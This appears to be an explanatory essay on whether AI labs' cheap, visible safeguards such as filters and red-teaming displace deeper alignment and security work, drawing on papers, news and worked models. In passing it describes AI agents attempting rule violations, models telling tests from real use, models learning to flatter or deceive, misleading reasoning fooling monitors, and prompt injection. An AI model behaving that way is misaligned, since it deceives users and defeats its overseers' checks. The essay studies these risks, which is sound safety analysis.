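# Do partial AI safeguards displace deeper safety investment?

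## How a safeguard can reduce other safety

Companies that build large AI models protect them partly with measures that are quick to add and easy to show to outsiders, such as filters that block dangerous answers, dashboards that track misuse, and published accounts of red-teaming (testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm). Other safety work, such as research into why models misbehave, is slow and mostly out of sight. Some people who study AI safety worry that the quick measures lead companies to do less of the slow work, or to release models they would otherwise have held back. Others think a company is safer with a filter than without one, because the filter adds another barrier.

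Suppose a lab finds that its newest model sometimes gives usable instructions for breaking into computer networks. It trains a second, smaller model to read every answer before the user sees it and block the dangerous ones. The filter does well in tests, so the lab opens the model to everyone, having previously offered it only to a few dozen vetted customers. One of its teams had planned to spend six months finding out why the model gives such answers despite its training to refuse, but with the filter running, managers move that team to the next release. Nobody acted in bad faith, and the filter blocks most of what it should. Whether the public ends up safer depends on how much the wider release and the team's reassignment offset the filter's benefit.

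The first of those decisions closely resembles one made in 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In April the company gave its new Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the company had gone from treating no existing safeguard as sufficient to a public release in less than three months. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the change was a new set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests involving hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model, and pass them to a weaker model. The company judged its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It also reported that misaligned behavior, such as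 deceiving users or helping them misuse the model, was low and about as common as in its previous model. The announcement gives no sign that Anthropic put off deeper safety work, so the case has no parallel to the postponed research.

### Partial safeguards and structural work

A *partial safeguard* blocks or detects some harms without removing their cause. Examples include an output filter, a monitor that flags suspicious accounts, and a round of red-teaming after which the lab patches the failures it found. *Structural safety work* costs more and addresses the causes of harm or strengthens an organization's ability to stop it. It includes alignment research (work on getting models to behave as people intend), infrastructure that makes a model very hard to steal, and an independent body with authority to halt a release.

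A partial safeguard can hide how often a model tries to break rules. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports separately how often an AI agent attempted a violation and how often the attempt took effect. In one stress condition, Llama 3.1, an older Meta model, attempted violations 82 percent of the time, but they took effect only 41 percent of the time because the guardrails around the model stopped half of them. Anyone who looked only at outcomes would have missed half of the attempts.

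In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI development with disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Their warning signs for AI companies include safety reviews that lack veto power and a habit of leaving safety to filters and guard models. They distinguish organizations that let people raise a concern from those that have agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. Engineers warned against launching Challenger in the cold, but their warnings did not control the decision. By that standard, even a senior review board is closer to a partial safeguard if it can only advise.

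Partial and structural safeguards differ in degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad survey of the evidence, separates techniques that make the model itself safer from external filters and monitors, but some techniques that change the model still resemble patches. In adversarial training, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers find new tricks and the developers train again. Machine "unlearning", which suppresses a dangerous capability after training, falls in between because current methods often fail to hold. Removing dangerous material from the training data comes closer to addressing the cause. Kroll and colleagues go further and count even alignment training as a fix to one component that leaves the incentives and authority around it unchanged. A rough test is how much of the danger would return if the measure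 were switched off, which for an output filter is nearly all of it.

### Three routes

*Risk compensation* means using a system more widely or more dangerously because it is safer, or seems safer. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of drivers in safer cars. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study of behavior during the COVID-19 pandemic, specifies that the behavior that lowers the risk must induce the behavior that raises it, not merely accompany it. The same study separates risk compensation from risk homeostasis, the stronger psychological hypothesis that people keep adjusting their conduct to hold perceived risk at a preferred level. A lab compensates if it decides that a filter makes a wider release acceptable, even if it isn't trying to hold risk at a preferred level.

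The Fable 5 release fits this definition because Anthropic had said in April that general access would wait for strong enough safeguards. The term describes a response to safety, not whether that response was worthwhile, so using it here is not a criticism. Wider use is the point of building the model, and users benefit from it.

*Crowding out* means doing less of one kind of safety work because another kind is already in place. It can happen through resources, when the people who build a filter would otherwise have studied the model, or through urgency, when the filter makes the remaining problem look less pressing. Crowding out through computing power has become less plausible, because newer filters need so little of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic filter added about 23 percent to computation, and describes a new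 one that uses a fortieth of the computation of the paper's own baseline classifier. Such a filter could still draw skilled people away from other work, since 29 Anthropic staff are listed on the paper and testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system. If it works well, it could also make other safety work seem less urgent.

*Displacement*, which is narrower than either term, is the loss of structural safety work that a developer would have done without the partial safeguard. A lab that releases more widely but continues its research has compensated for risk without displacing any of that work.

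The remaining way a safeguard can reduce other safety is by easing pressure from people who don't make the decision. Regulators, customers and staff all push companies toward costly safety work, but they may stop once a visible measure is in place. The best evidence comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programs by firms made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. Malhotra explained in a 2019 article for Stanford GSB that firms signal they are solving the problem themselves so that onerous rules look unnecessary.

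AI companies have tried something similar. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI asked the Trump administration for a narrow, voluntary federal framework that would override state AI laws, when more than 700 state bills were pending. In return, the government could test new models, which most of the top labs had already promised to allow. The request shows what OpenAI wanted, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI's existing safeguards made any official less demanding. Later events suggest the tactic has limits. Anthropic released Fable 5 with new classifiers, but three days later a US export-control directive led it to suspend access to the model. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that by late June, AI executives were asking for formal rules because they found the government's improvised controls worse.

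### What would otherwise have happened

All three routes are causal claims, so testing them requires a comparison with the same company, in the same market, without the safeguard. Nobody can observe that alternative. A weak filter, such as one that misses half of all attacks, displaces no deeper safety work if the company would not have done that work anyway. A small budget for alignment research doesn't prove displacement either, because the budget may have been small before the filter existed, or might have been even smaller without it.

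Google's photo app shows how hard it is to tell whether a safeguard displaced a deeper fix, even with years of hindsight. In 2015 the app labeled photos of two Black people as "gorillas", and Google responded by blocking the label. Eight years later The New York Times tested the app on 44 images for *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). The app found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, chimpanzees or monkeys. Two former employees traced the original error to a training set with too few photos of Black people, so there was an underlying cause to fix, but the crude block was still in place.

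This looks like displacement, and may be, but the block's survival does not prove it. Google said that it had also diversified its image data in those years. A computer scientist at Rice University guessed that the software could by then tell primates from people and that the company feared the embarrassment of another mistake. If so, the deeper work went ahead while the block stayed in place. To show displacement, one would need to know what Google would have spent on the data if it could not have blocked the label.

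### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical system causes 100 incidents a year and a filter is expected to prevent 60 of them. If nothing else changed, 40 would remain. Reassured by the filter, the company lets use grow by half, which raises the total to 60. It also neglects structural work, so the rate of incidents rises by a tenth and the total reaches 66. Incidents therefore fall by 34 a year instead of 60. The *offset*, meaning the share of a safeguard's expected benefit lost to changes in behavior, is 26 out of 60, or 43 percent.

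| Step | Incidents a year | Added by this step | Share of the expected benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | | |
| Filter, nothing else changes | 40 | | |
| Use grows by half (risk compensation) | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| Neglected structural work raises the rate by a tenth (crowding out) | 66 | 6 | 10% |

The split depends a little on the order of counting. If the neglected work is counted first, it adds 4 incidents and wider use adds 22, instead of 6 and 20. The difference of 2 comes from both causes together, because the higher incident rate also applies to the additional use. Reduced outside pressure has no separate row because it acts through these same two causes. If a regulator is satisfied by the filter and drops a plan to cap the system's use or to require the structural work, the effect is already counted in the 20 (wider use) or the 6 (neglected work).

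More generally, if the filter stops a share *e* of incidents, use grows by a factor *u*, and the rate of incidents rises by a factor *r*, the offset is (1 − *e*)(*ur* − 1)/*e*. The safeguard has increased risk when the offset passes 100 percent, which happens once *ur* exceeds 1/(1 − *e*). For the filter above that threshold is 2.5, and a company would have to be quite reckless to reach it. For a filter that stops only 20 incidents in 100, the threshold is 1.25, and the same growth and the same neglect would turn the remaining 80 incidents into 132. A safeguard increases risk only when a company reacts strongly to a weak filter, so it matters a lot whether the company knows how good its filter is.

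The 43 percent offset also depends on the assumption that use and structural work would have stayed the same without the filter. Suppose use would have grown by half anyway. The company would then have had 150 incidents without the filter. The filter should have prevented 90 of them, but it prevented 84, so the offset falls to 7 percent even though the number of actual incidents is still 66.

### What the disagreement turns on

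A safeguard can lead a developer to make bolder releases only if caution had been holding it back. A developer already moving as fast as it could has little room to speed up, but if it was holding back a great deal, simple economic models allow the added risk from bolder releases to exceed the safety gain. The evidence on restraint is mixed, sometimes within one company. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. That same month, Thomas (2026) wrote in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that Anthropic had recently abandoned a safety guarantee for new releases, citing its competitors. Several labs have also written restraint into their safety frameworks, their published policies on which risks to test for and what to do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Amazon's framework, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarizes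 it, rules out public deployment of a model past that threshold unless appropriate mitigations are in place. Where such a rule is holding back a release, adding the required safeguard allows the release to go ahead.

If a lab's safety budget is fixed, assigning engineers to a filter leaves fewer for other safety work. But safety budgets may grow when someone finds a problem, and red-teaming is meant to find problems. An alarming result could persuade a lab to fund the structural work that pessimists expect red-teaming to crowd out.

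Outsiders can check little of this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers differ widely in what they disclose about their safeguards, and there are no standardized external audits of whether labs follow their safety frameworks. Even accurate figures can mislead. The company in the worked example could truthfully announce that incidents per use had fallen by 56 percent, when total incidents had fallen by only 34 percent.

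People also disagree about whether protections fail independently. Combining a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and monitors is *defense in depth*, an arrangement in which harm occurs only if every layer fails. If three layers each miss one attack in ten and their misses are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets through, but if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten does. Kroll and colleagues warn that organizations often multiply small failure probabilities as if the failures were independent and then ignore the result as negligible, although the parts of a real system interact. The more the layers' failures overlap, the more a lab loses by neglecting structural safety work.

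## The case that cheap, visible safeguards displace deeper safety work

Critics of AI labs argue that a cheap, visible safeguard earns a company more trust than it deserves, and that a trusted company has little reason to pay for harder safety work. They rarely say that filters and red-teaming are worthless. They have a good deal of evidence that labs get too much credit, but much less about how labs then use their money and staff.

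### Safety-washing

*Safetywashing*, a short 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, helped spread its title, adapted from "greenwashing", as the name for this accusation. The post opens with the example of Chevron, an oil company that owns a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. According to a book hostile to the company, Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. The post predicted that as money and attention flowed into AI safety research, more people would similarly find it worthwhile to pass their projects off as part of it.

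The post's one AI example was a startup that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". The author suspected that the project would do harm, but had read only the company's website.

Safety-washing means presenting work as a larger contribution to safety than it is, and it doesn't require a lie. Hotels save on laundry by asking guests to reuse their towels, but according to the post, the signs probably also help the environment a little, and some of the people who put them up sincerely care. A lab could likewise believe in its filter, be right that it helps, and still lead customers to overestimate how much it helps.

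Critics expect several harms. People may buy from or work for a company they would have avoided had they known more. The public may prepare less for a danger that seems under control. The important harm for displacement is that outside pressure eases, since a company that can win approval with a label doesn't need to do the work the label describes. It might set up a safety team and put the team forward for interviews, but give it almost no say over releases.

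### Safety tests that reward general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how much the field's own tests let labs exaggerate their progress on safety. If a safety test mostly measures how capable a model is, a lab can raise its score by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and computed the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This component captured about 71 percent of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they match, 0 when they are unrelated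 and −1 when one reverses the other. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

| Benchmark | Property tested (a higher score means safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
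| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that get around refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general ability. Some other safety scores fell as ability rose, because more capable models tended to flatter users more and show more knowledge of weapons. These declines are at least as important for the critics' case, since a lab could have published rising scores for truthfulness and ethics while other safety properties got worse.

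Ren and colleagues also found developers using a test against its makers' advice. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes some questions whose answers are in the accompanying text. Its makers added these questions only as a comparison, and scores on them correlated with capability at 0.77. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported the scores as a safety result.

A more capable model may really repeat fewer misconceptions, so a high correlation with capability doesn't mean that the improvement is fake. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should spend less time on problems that bigger models will solve anyway. They also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because a test can be unrelated to both capability and safety.

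Their models, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are now several generations old, so the exact figures are out of date. Later researchers have studied the same question and found that the answer depends a lot on details such as the scoring method and the number of models tested. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of the tests, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behavior as safe or unsafe. When they scored it by average accuracy on the two kinds of record, the results had a 0.71 correlation with scores on a general knowledge test. When they counted only how many harmless records the model recognized as harmless, the correlation was 0.16. Under R-Judge's official score, a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results. They also warn against relying on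 small samples, because two of the tests had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models but 0.02 across 18.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and found that tests supposedly measuring the same safety property often ranked the models quite differently. Some of this may be innocent, because people can reasonably mean different things by "bias", but it still leaves a company free to choose the test that suits it. Two years after the earlier warning about BBQ, they also found that BBQ's accuracy score tracked reasoning tests more closely than other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias test reported in recent commercial releases.

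Persuasion tests may have the same problem. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites a large study with human participants in which bigger models lost most of their persuasive advantage once researchers accounted for basics such as staying on topic. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and reports that 81 percent test only for risks their designers already knew about, and that only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. A good score on most of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about new dangers or about how bad the remaining failures would be.

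### Red-teaming as a stamp of approval

Red-teaming has drawn similar criticism. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) asked whether it was a silver bullet or "security theater", a display that reassures people without protecting them much. They surveyed 104 research papers and examined six exercises for which they found public accounts, including tests of OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude.

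The exercises had little in common beyond the name. Two accounts describe six or seven months of testing before release, while crowdworkers and visitors to a hacker conference had about 30 to 50 minutes for each task. Some of the hurried testers kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of the harmful behavior testers found. Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose seriousness people disagree about, such as offensive language, and 19 dealt only with risks that almost everyone would want to prevent, such as leaks of private data.

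All six exercises found problems, but none ended in a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a company's own testers have a conflict of interest and may never recommend blocking a release, while outside testers might recommend it but usually can't enforce it. Companies also said little about what they had fixed. The researchers warn that under these conditions red-teaming could be reduced to "an approval-stamping process", in which a company presents its testing as an assurance in itself.

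Six releases out of six is weaker evidence than it seems, because a lab that finds a problem, fixes it and then releases the model has used red-teaming as it should. The exercises also date from 2023 or earlier, and Anthropic has since withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Feffer and colleagues don't want less red-teaming. In every case, it revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They ask for clearer rules on who tests, what they test for and what they must report.

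A year later, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argued in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI companies had adopted only a narrow part of an older practice. In armies and intelligence services, a red team challenges the plan itself. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, for instance, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view. AI companies mostly give testers a finished model and ask them to break it. Majumdar and colleagues propose that red teams work through seven stages, from the first idea to the system's retirement, and start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Once the model is finished, it is too late for that question to change anything. They also warn that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if nobody tracks the findings and checks the fixes.

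Some practitioners accept part of this criticism. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of work at Microsoft, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current efforts and says red teams should attack whole systems, not just models. But to establish displacement, the critics would need to show that narrow red-teaming replaced a broader kind. Majumdar and colleagues give no example of an AI company that gave up broader red-teaming for the narrower kind.

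Kroll and colleagues make the harshest version of the complaint. They describe much auditing and documentation of AI models as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals", and warn that organizations come to perform risk management for its own sake. One of their cases looks much like displacement. When Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it suppressed many of the related safety activities under business pressure. It told regulators that the subsystem's record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety. The airliner's version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Boeing used evidence of safety in place of safety work, but it's less clear that the evidence caused the cuts, since a company under that much pressure might have found another excuse.

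### Why effort follows credit

The critics' best theoretical support comes from economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. Pay for results changes how these workers divide their attention as well as how hard they work. The paper's leading example is a school that pays teachers according to their students' test scores. Teachers may then work harder on the basic skills in the test but neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test leaves out.

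Suppose the employer can measure one task and not the other. In the model, the best rate of reward for the measured task then rises with

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is what the employer gains from a little more measured work, and B₂ is the gain from a little more unmeasured work. The C terms describe how burdensome the work is for the worker, and their ratio gives how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If that loss is large enough, the employer should not reward results at all, even when it can measure them perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodeling contracts so seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. Homeowners can easily check the date but not the quality of the work, and a hurried builder would neglect quality.

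In the AI version, the lab is the worker, and the employer is the customers, investors, journalists and regulators whose approval it wants. They can read a red-team report or see how many attacks a filter blocked, but they can't easily tell whether alignment research is going well. If they reward what they can see, the lab has reason to move people out of alignment research, even if everyone involved is honest and every published figure is accurate.

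The conclusion depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same people and attention, which makes C₁₂ positive. If one kind makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and rewarding the visible work produces more of both. For example, red-teamers might discover a failure that alignment researchers then explain. For tasks that do compete, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest assigning them to different people. A lab could protect its structural work with a budget and staff that nobody can reassign to filters. A separate alignment team partly does this, though the same executives usually decide the size of both teams.

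### A lab with ten units to spend

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. A lab has 10 units of money and staff time to divide between visible work, *v*, and hidden work, *h*. Its total risk reduction is √*v* + 2√*h*. The square roots mean each extra unit helps less than the one before, and the 2 means hidden work reduces risk twice as much as the same amount of visible work.

The split is best when one more unit of spending would reduce risk equally in either place. That happens when *h* is four times *v*, so the lab should spend 2 on visible work and 8 on hidden work, which reduces risk by 7.07.

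If outsiders give visible work triple credit, a lab seeking the most credit maximizes 3√*v* + 2√*h* instead, and spends about 6.9 on visible work and 3.1 on hidden work. The real risk reduction, still √*v* + 2√*h*, falls to 6.14.

| Situation | Budget | Visible work | Hidden work | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible measures don't exist | 10 | 0 | 10 | 6.32 |
| Best split | 10 | 2 | 8 | 7.07 |
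| Triple credit for visible work | 10 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 6.14 |
| Triple credit, larger budget | 13.3 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 7.07 |

Hidden work falls by more than 60 percent, but protection falls by only 13 percent because the extra visible work does some good. The lab still ends up slightly less safe than it would be without visible measures (6.14 against 6.32). In this example, that happens once visible work gets more than about 2.7 times the credit it deserves. If the credit is less exaggerated, the lab does less hidden work but is still safer than it would be without visible measures. The comparison favors the critics' case because it assumes that a lab with no visible measures would have spent all 10 units on hidden work.

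The best split also shifts 2 units from hidden to visible work, and this displacement makes the lab safer. Showing that filters took people away from alignment research is therefore not enough to show that anyone is worse off.

Defenders of visible safeguards can reply that the budget will grow beyond 10, because executives have a reason to spend more on safety overall if customers and regulators reward safety they can see. With the same lopsided split, increasing the budget by about a third, to about 13.3, would restore the full risk reduction of 7.07.

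This answers a critic who cares about total risk, but it may not satisfy one who thinks the worst dangers have causes that no filter can address. The larger budget still includes only 4.1 of hidden work, about half of what the best split would give. The budget would have to grow to 26 to bring hidden work back to 8. Nobody knows how much extra credit real labs get for visible work, or how much their safety budgets grow in response, so the example can't show which side is right.

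### From too much credit to less work

Most of these critics object to exaggeration and poor tests, and only warn of displacement. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a March 2026 post by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that displacement is happening. It criticizes organizations that test labs' models from outside, such as METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. The post argues that such tests matter only if the law forces a company to act on a bad result, and that they "crowd out effort at passing such regulations". The author knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked, delayed or restricted. The post adds that evaluators depend on the labs for access to models, and that testing for danger leaves the public to prove a model harmful when the company should have to prove it safe.

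Commenters disputed this. One pointed out that AI laws already exist, including the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, and said that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting such laws passed. Another argued that lawmakers find it easier to require testing when organizations that can do it already exist. They have a point, but neither they nor the author could say how many evaluators would have gone into campaigning without evaluation work to do. The post is also about people outside the labs, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that any lab cut its own structural work.

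The research on tests also lacks this comparison. Ren and colleagues write that popular benchmarks influence where research effort and funding go, which is plausible, but they measured scores, not budgets. Feffer and colleagues couldn't see the companies' private testing or know what the companies would have done without red-teaming. Critics also cite poor grades on the AI Safety Index, an outside scorecard of the labs, and some labs' weakened pledges to pause. But competition could explain either just as well as the use of filters could.

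Low investment may even cause safety-washing, rather than result from it. A lab that never meant to pay for structural work has the most to gain from exaggerating how well its filters work. In that case, more honest publicity would not raise the lab's investment unless customers or regulators responded by demanding more.

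## The case that partial safeguards add protection

People reject the displacement claim for two different reasons. The *complementarity view* is that filters, monitors and tests support structural safety work, or at least allow more time for it. The *no-restraint objection* is that AI companies are already moving about as fast as they can, so adding a safeguard can't make them go faster.

### No safeguard is reliable enough alone

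The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) assessed the common safeguards at every stage, from choosing training data to monitoring finished models, and found that most are useful, though none is dependable.

| Safeguard | What it does well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Greatly reduce accidental harm and misuse | Some attacks still get through |
| Training on human feedback | Teaches helpful and harmless behavior | Can also teach a model to flatter or deceive |
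| Monitors that read a model's written reasoning | Reveal flaws in how it reasons | The written reasoning can be misleading |
| Sandboxing (limiting what an AI agent can affect) | Limits the damage an agent can do | Rules out some useful tasks |
| Human approval of decisions | Essential in some safety-critical uses | People trust the system too much and can't match its speed |
| Interpretability and verification tools | Offer stronger assurance that a model is safe | Rest on assumptions and rarely compete with other methods |

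The last row matters most for displacement because interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is the kind of research critics fear filters will push aside. Bengio and colleagues report that commercial systems have made little use of it so far, and that mathematical proofs of safety don't yet scale to large models. A lab that dropped its filters to focus on this research would have no reliable replacement for some time.

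Bengio and colleagues compare AI safeguards to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which don't fully prevent infection on their own but reduce it substantially together. The comparison holds only to the extent that the safeguards fail on different occasions. Bengio and colleagues caution that layering mainly helps with accidents, malfunctions and deliberate misuse, and may help less with broad social harms.

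Safeguards appear to be improving. In prompt injection, a common attack, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. In developers' own figures for models released between May 2024 and August 2025, attackers given ten attempts succeeded less often over time, though their success rate remained fairly high. Bengio and colleagues surveyed evidence from before December 2025, so they could not cover the newest filters. A bigger gap is that companies report few incidents, which makes it hard to tell how much harm any safeguard prevents in ordinary use.

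This argument would fail if a single structural method became reliable enough to use alone. The closest example comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as adding defenses afterward, though it may also remove useful abilities. If similar results held for other dangers, heavy spending on late-stage defenses would be harder to justify.

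### Protection while the deeper work continues

Some harms need a response before structural solutions are ready. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail, fake intimate images and hacking, and attackers linked to governments also use it for hacking. Much structural work is slow even when nobody neglects it. For example, protecting models from theft by the most capable attackers would require companies to secure their hardware supply chains and buildings, which Bengio and colleagues expect to take years.

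This is a good argument for having a fraud filter, but it applies less well to dangers that have not yet appeared, since a filter that catches scams does little about a model that evades human control. The argument would also be weaker if total harm stayed the same after companies installed the filters, or if structural projects with a fixed schedule began to fall behind once the filters were running.

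Even if a company eventually responds to a safeguard by taking more risks, it usually needs time to do so, and the public is safer until then. How much this is worth depends on the size of the eventual response. In the hypothetical system with 100 incidents a year, the weaker filter stops only 20 of them, and the company's reaction eventually raises the total to 132. If that reaction arrives after exactly a year, there are 20 fewer incidents in the first year and 32 more in each later year, so the early gain is gone about seven and a half months into the second year. With the better filter, which was expected to stop 60 incidents, there are 60 fewer in the first year and 34 fewer in each later year.

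A delay in compensation makes a worthwhile safeguard more beneficial, but it makes a harmful one worth having only if someone uses the time to develop something better. The delay also makes compensation harder to detect, because a study that ends after a few months will measure benefits that later disappear.

When a company builds a safeguard in order to release a model, the added protection and the wider use begin on the same day. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Fable 5 to the public together with the classifiers that it said made the release safe enough. A pattern of such releases would count heavily against the argument from timing.

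Skeptics of displacement also point out that engineers in other fields have rarely worried about risk compensation and have still made their products safer. If compensation usually canceled the benefit, most past safety work would have been a mistake. This is a fair reason to doubt displacement at first, but AI may differ in two important ways. Developers can build a model without understanding it well, so fixing known problems could reduce their fear much more than it reduces the danger. Car makers can also correct their estimates after crashes, while a sufficiently bad AI failure might leave no chance to learn. Comparing labs' risk estimates with what happens after release could test this. If serious failures kept surprising labs that had just added a safeguard, the record of other fields would be a poor guide to AI.

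### Testing can create demand for deeper work

Testing affects a company's caution differently than a filter does, because a filter makes a known problem less pressing, while a test may reveal a problem that nobody knew about. If managers overestimate how well a filter works, a red team that gets past it gives them a more accurate view.

Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 give this argument some support. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said two developments added urgency to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment. One was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The other was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might cross its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber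 risks* reports that OpenAI gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects into more secure computing environments.

One of OpenAI's new measures also shows how a partial safeguard can make a structural one more useful. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately. The monitor can't stop a run without that rule, but it provides most of the alarms that staff apply the rule to.

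Still, OpenAI described its own priorities and did not publish a budget. An incident partly prompted those priorities, so they can't be attributed to testing alone. Earlier, in 2025, several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and they responded by releasing the models with additional safeguards. That may have been sensible, but it is less encouraging because testing led to more partial safeguards, which are not structural work.

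Testing may also become less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. They also warn that a red team's failure to find a problem is not good evidence that the risk is low, particularly if the team had little time or access. The argument for testing would be much weaker if labs kept responding to bad results by adding another filter without strengthening their research, security or power to halt a release.

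### Modest rules as stepping stones

A version of the complementarity view applies to law. In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) considers whether modest rules help or hinder strong ones. His assessment is especially useful because he is not inclined to favor half measures. He wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, and thinks weak rules can do little by themselves to prevent human extinction.

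He thinks partial safeguards are valuable mainly because they could make stronger rules possible. A government can't enforce a ban unless it knows who can build advanced systems, so it needs some way to monitor developers or their hardware. A standards body could work out what good practice looks like and later oversee it. If companies have to publish safety tests and the law protects whistleblowers, the public is more likely to hear about frightening behavior in time to demand action.

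Dickens is less sure that passing a weak law makes politicians more willing to pass a strong one. He found examples for and against this, and where a strong law did follow, a general shift in attitudes could have produced both laws. The most rigorous relevant research he found was a 1983 review of the "foot-in-the-door" effect, the idea that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. Its results were mixed, and some pointed in the opposite direction.

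He lists several downsides:

- **Opportunity cost.** Campaigners could spend the same time on stronger rules, and Dickens thinks this would probably be better. The cost is small for an organization that merely endorses a modest bill. He points out that California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act, another modest bill, were not competing with stronger ones.
- **Regulation fatigue.** Politicians may feel that they have already dealt with the problem. This is the closest to displacement, and Dickens finds the evidence unclear.
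- **Slower technological progress.** He counts this as a real loss, but one that the reduction in extinction risk easily justifies.
- **Interference with companies' own rules.** Modest laws might get in the way of more sensible self-regulation. Dickens doubts this, because he doesn't trust the companies to do the right thing unprompted.

Individual rules can also backfire. A company that must publish a safety framework and then follow it may write one that commits it to nothing. Governments learn from required tests for dangerous abilities, but the tests also give companies a score to aim for. Dickens concludes that weak rules are good and strong rules are a lot better, but he admits that his arguments for concentrating on strong rules are far from definitive.

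His case for monitoring and standards bodies is more convincing than the hope that small laws build support for larger ones. But it doesn't easily extend to safeguards that companies adopt voluntarily, because a company can switch off its own dashboard, while a law can leave behind inspectors, records and legal powers. In the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programs reduced support for strict regulation, but those programs created no public body that could later enforce tougher rules. The stepping-stone argument would look weak if legislators kept citing modest AI laws as a reason to reject stronger ones, or if the new agencies gathered information that nobody used.

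### Developers with no caution to give up

The no-restraint objection doesn't depend on safeguards helping structural work. In the earlier worked example, the offset falls from 43 percent to 7 percent if use would have grown by half even without the filter.

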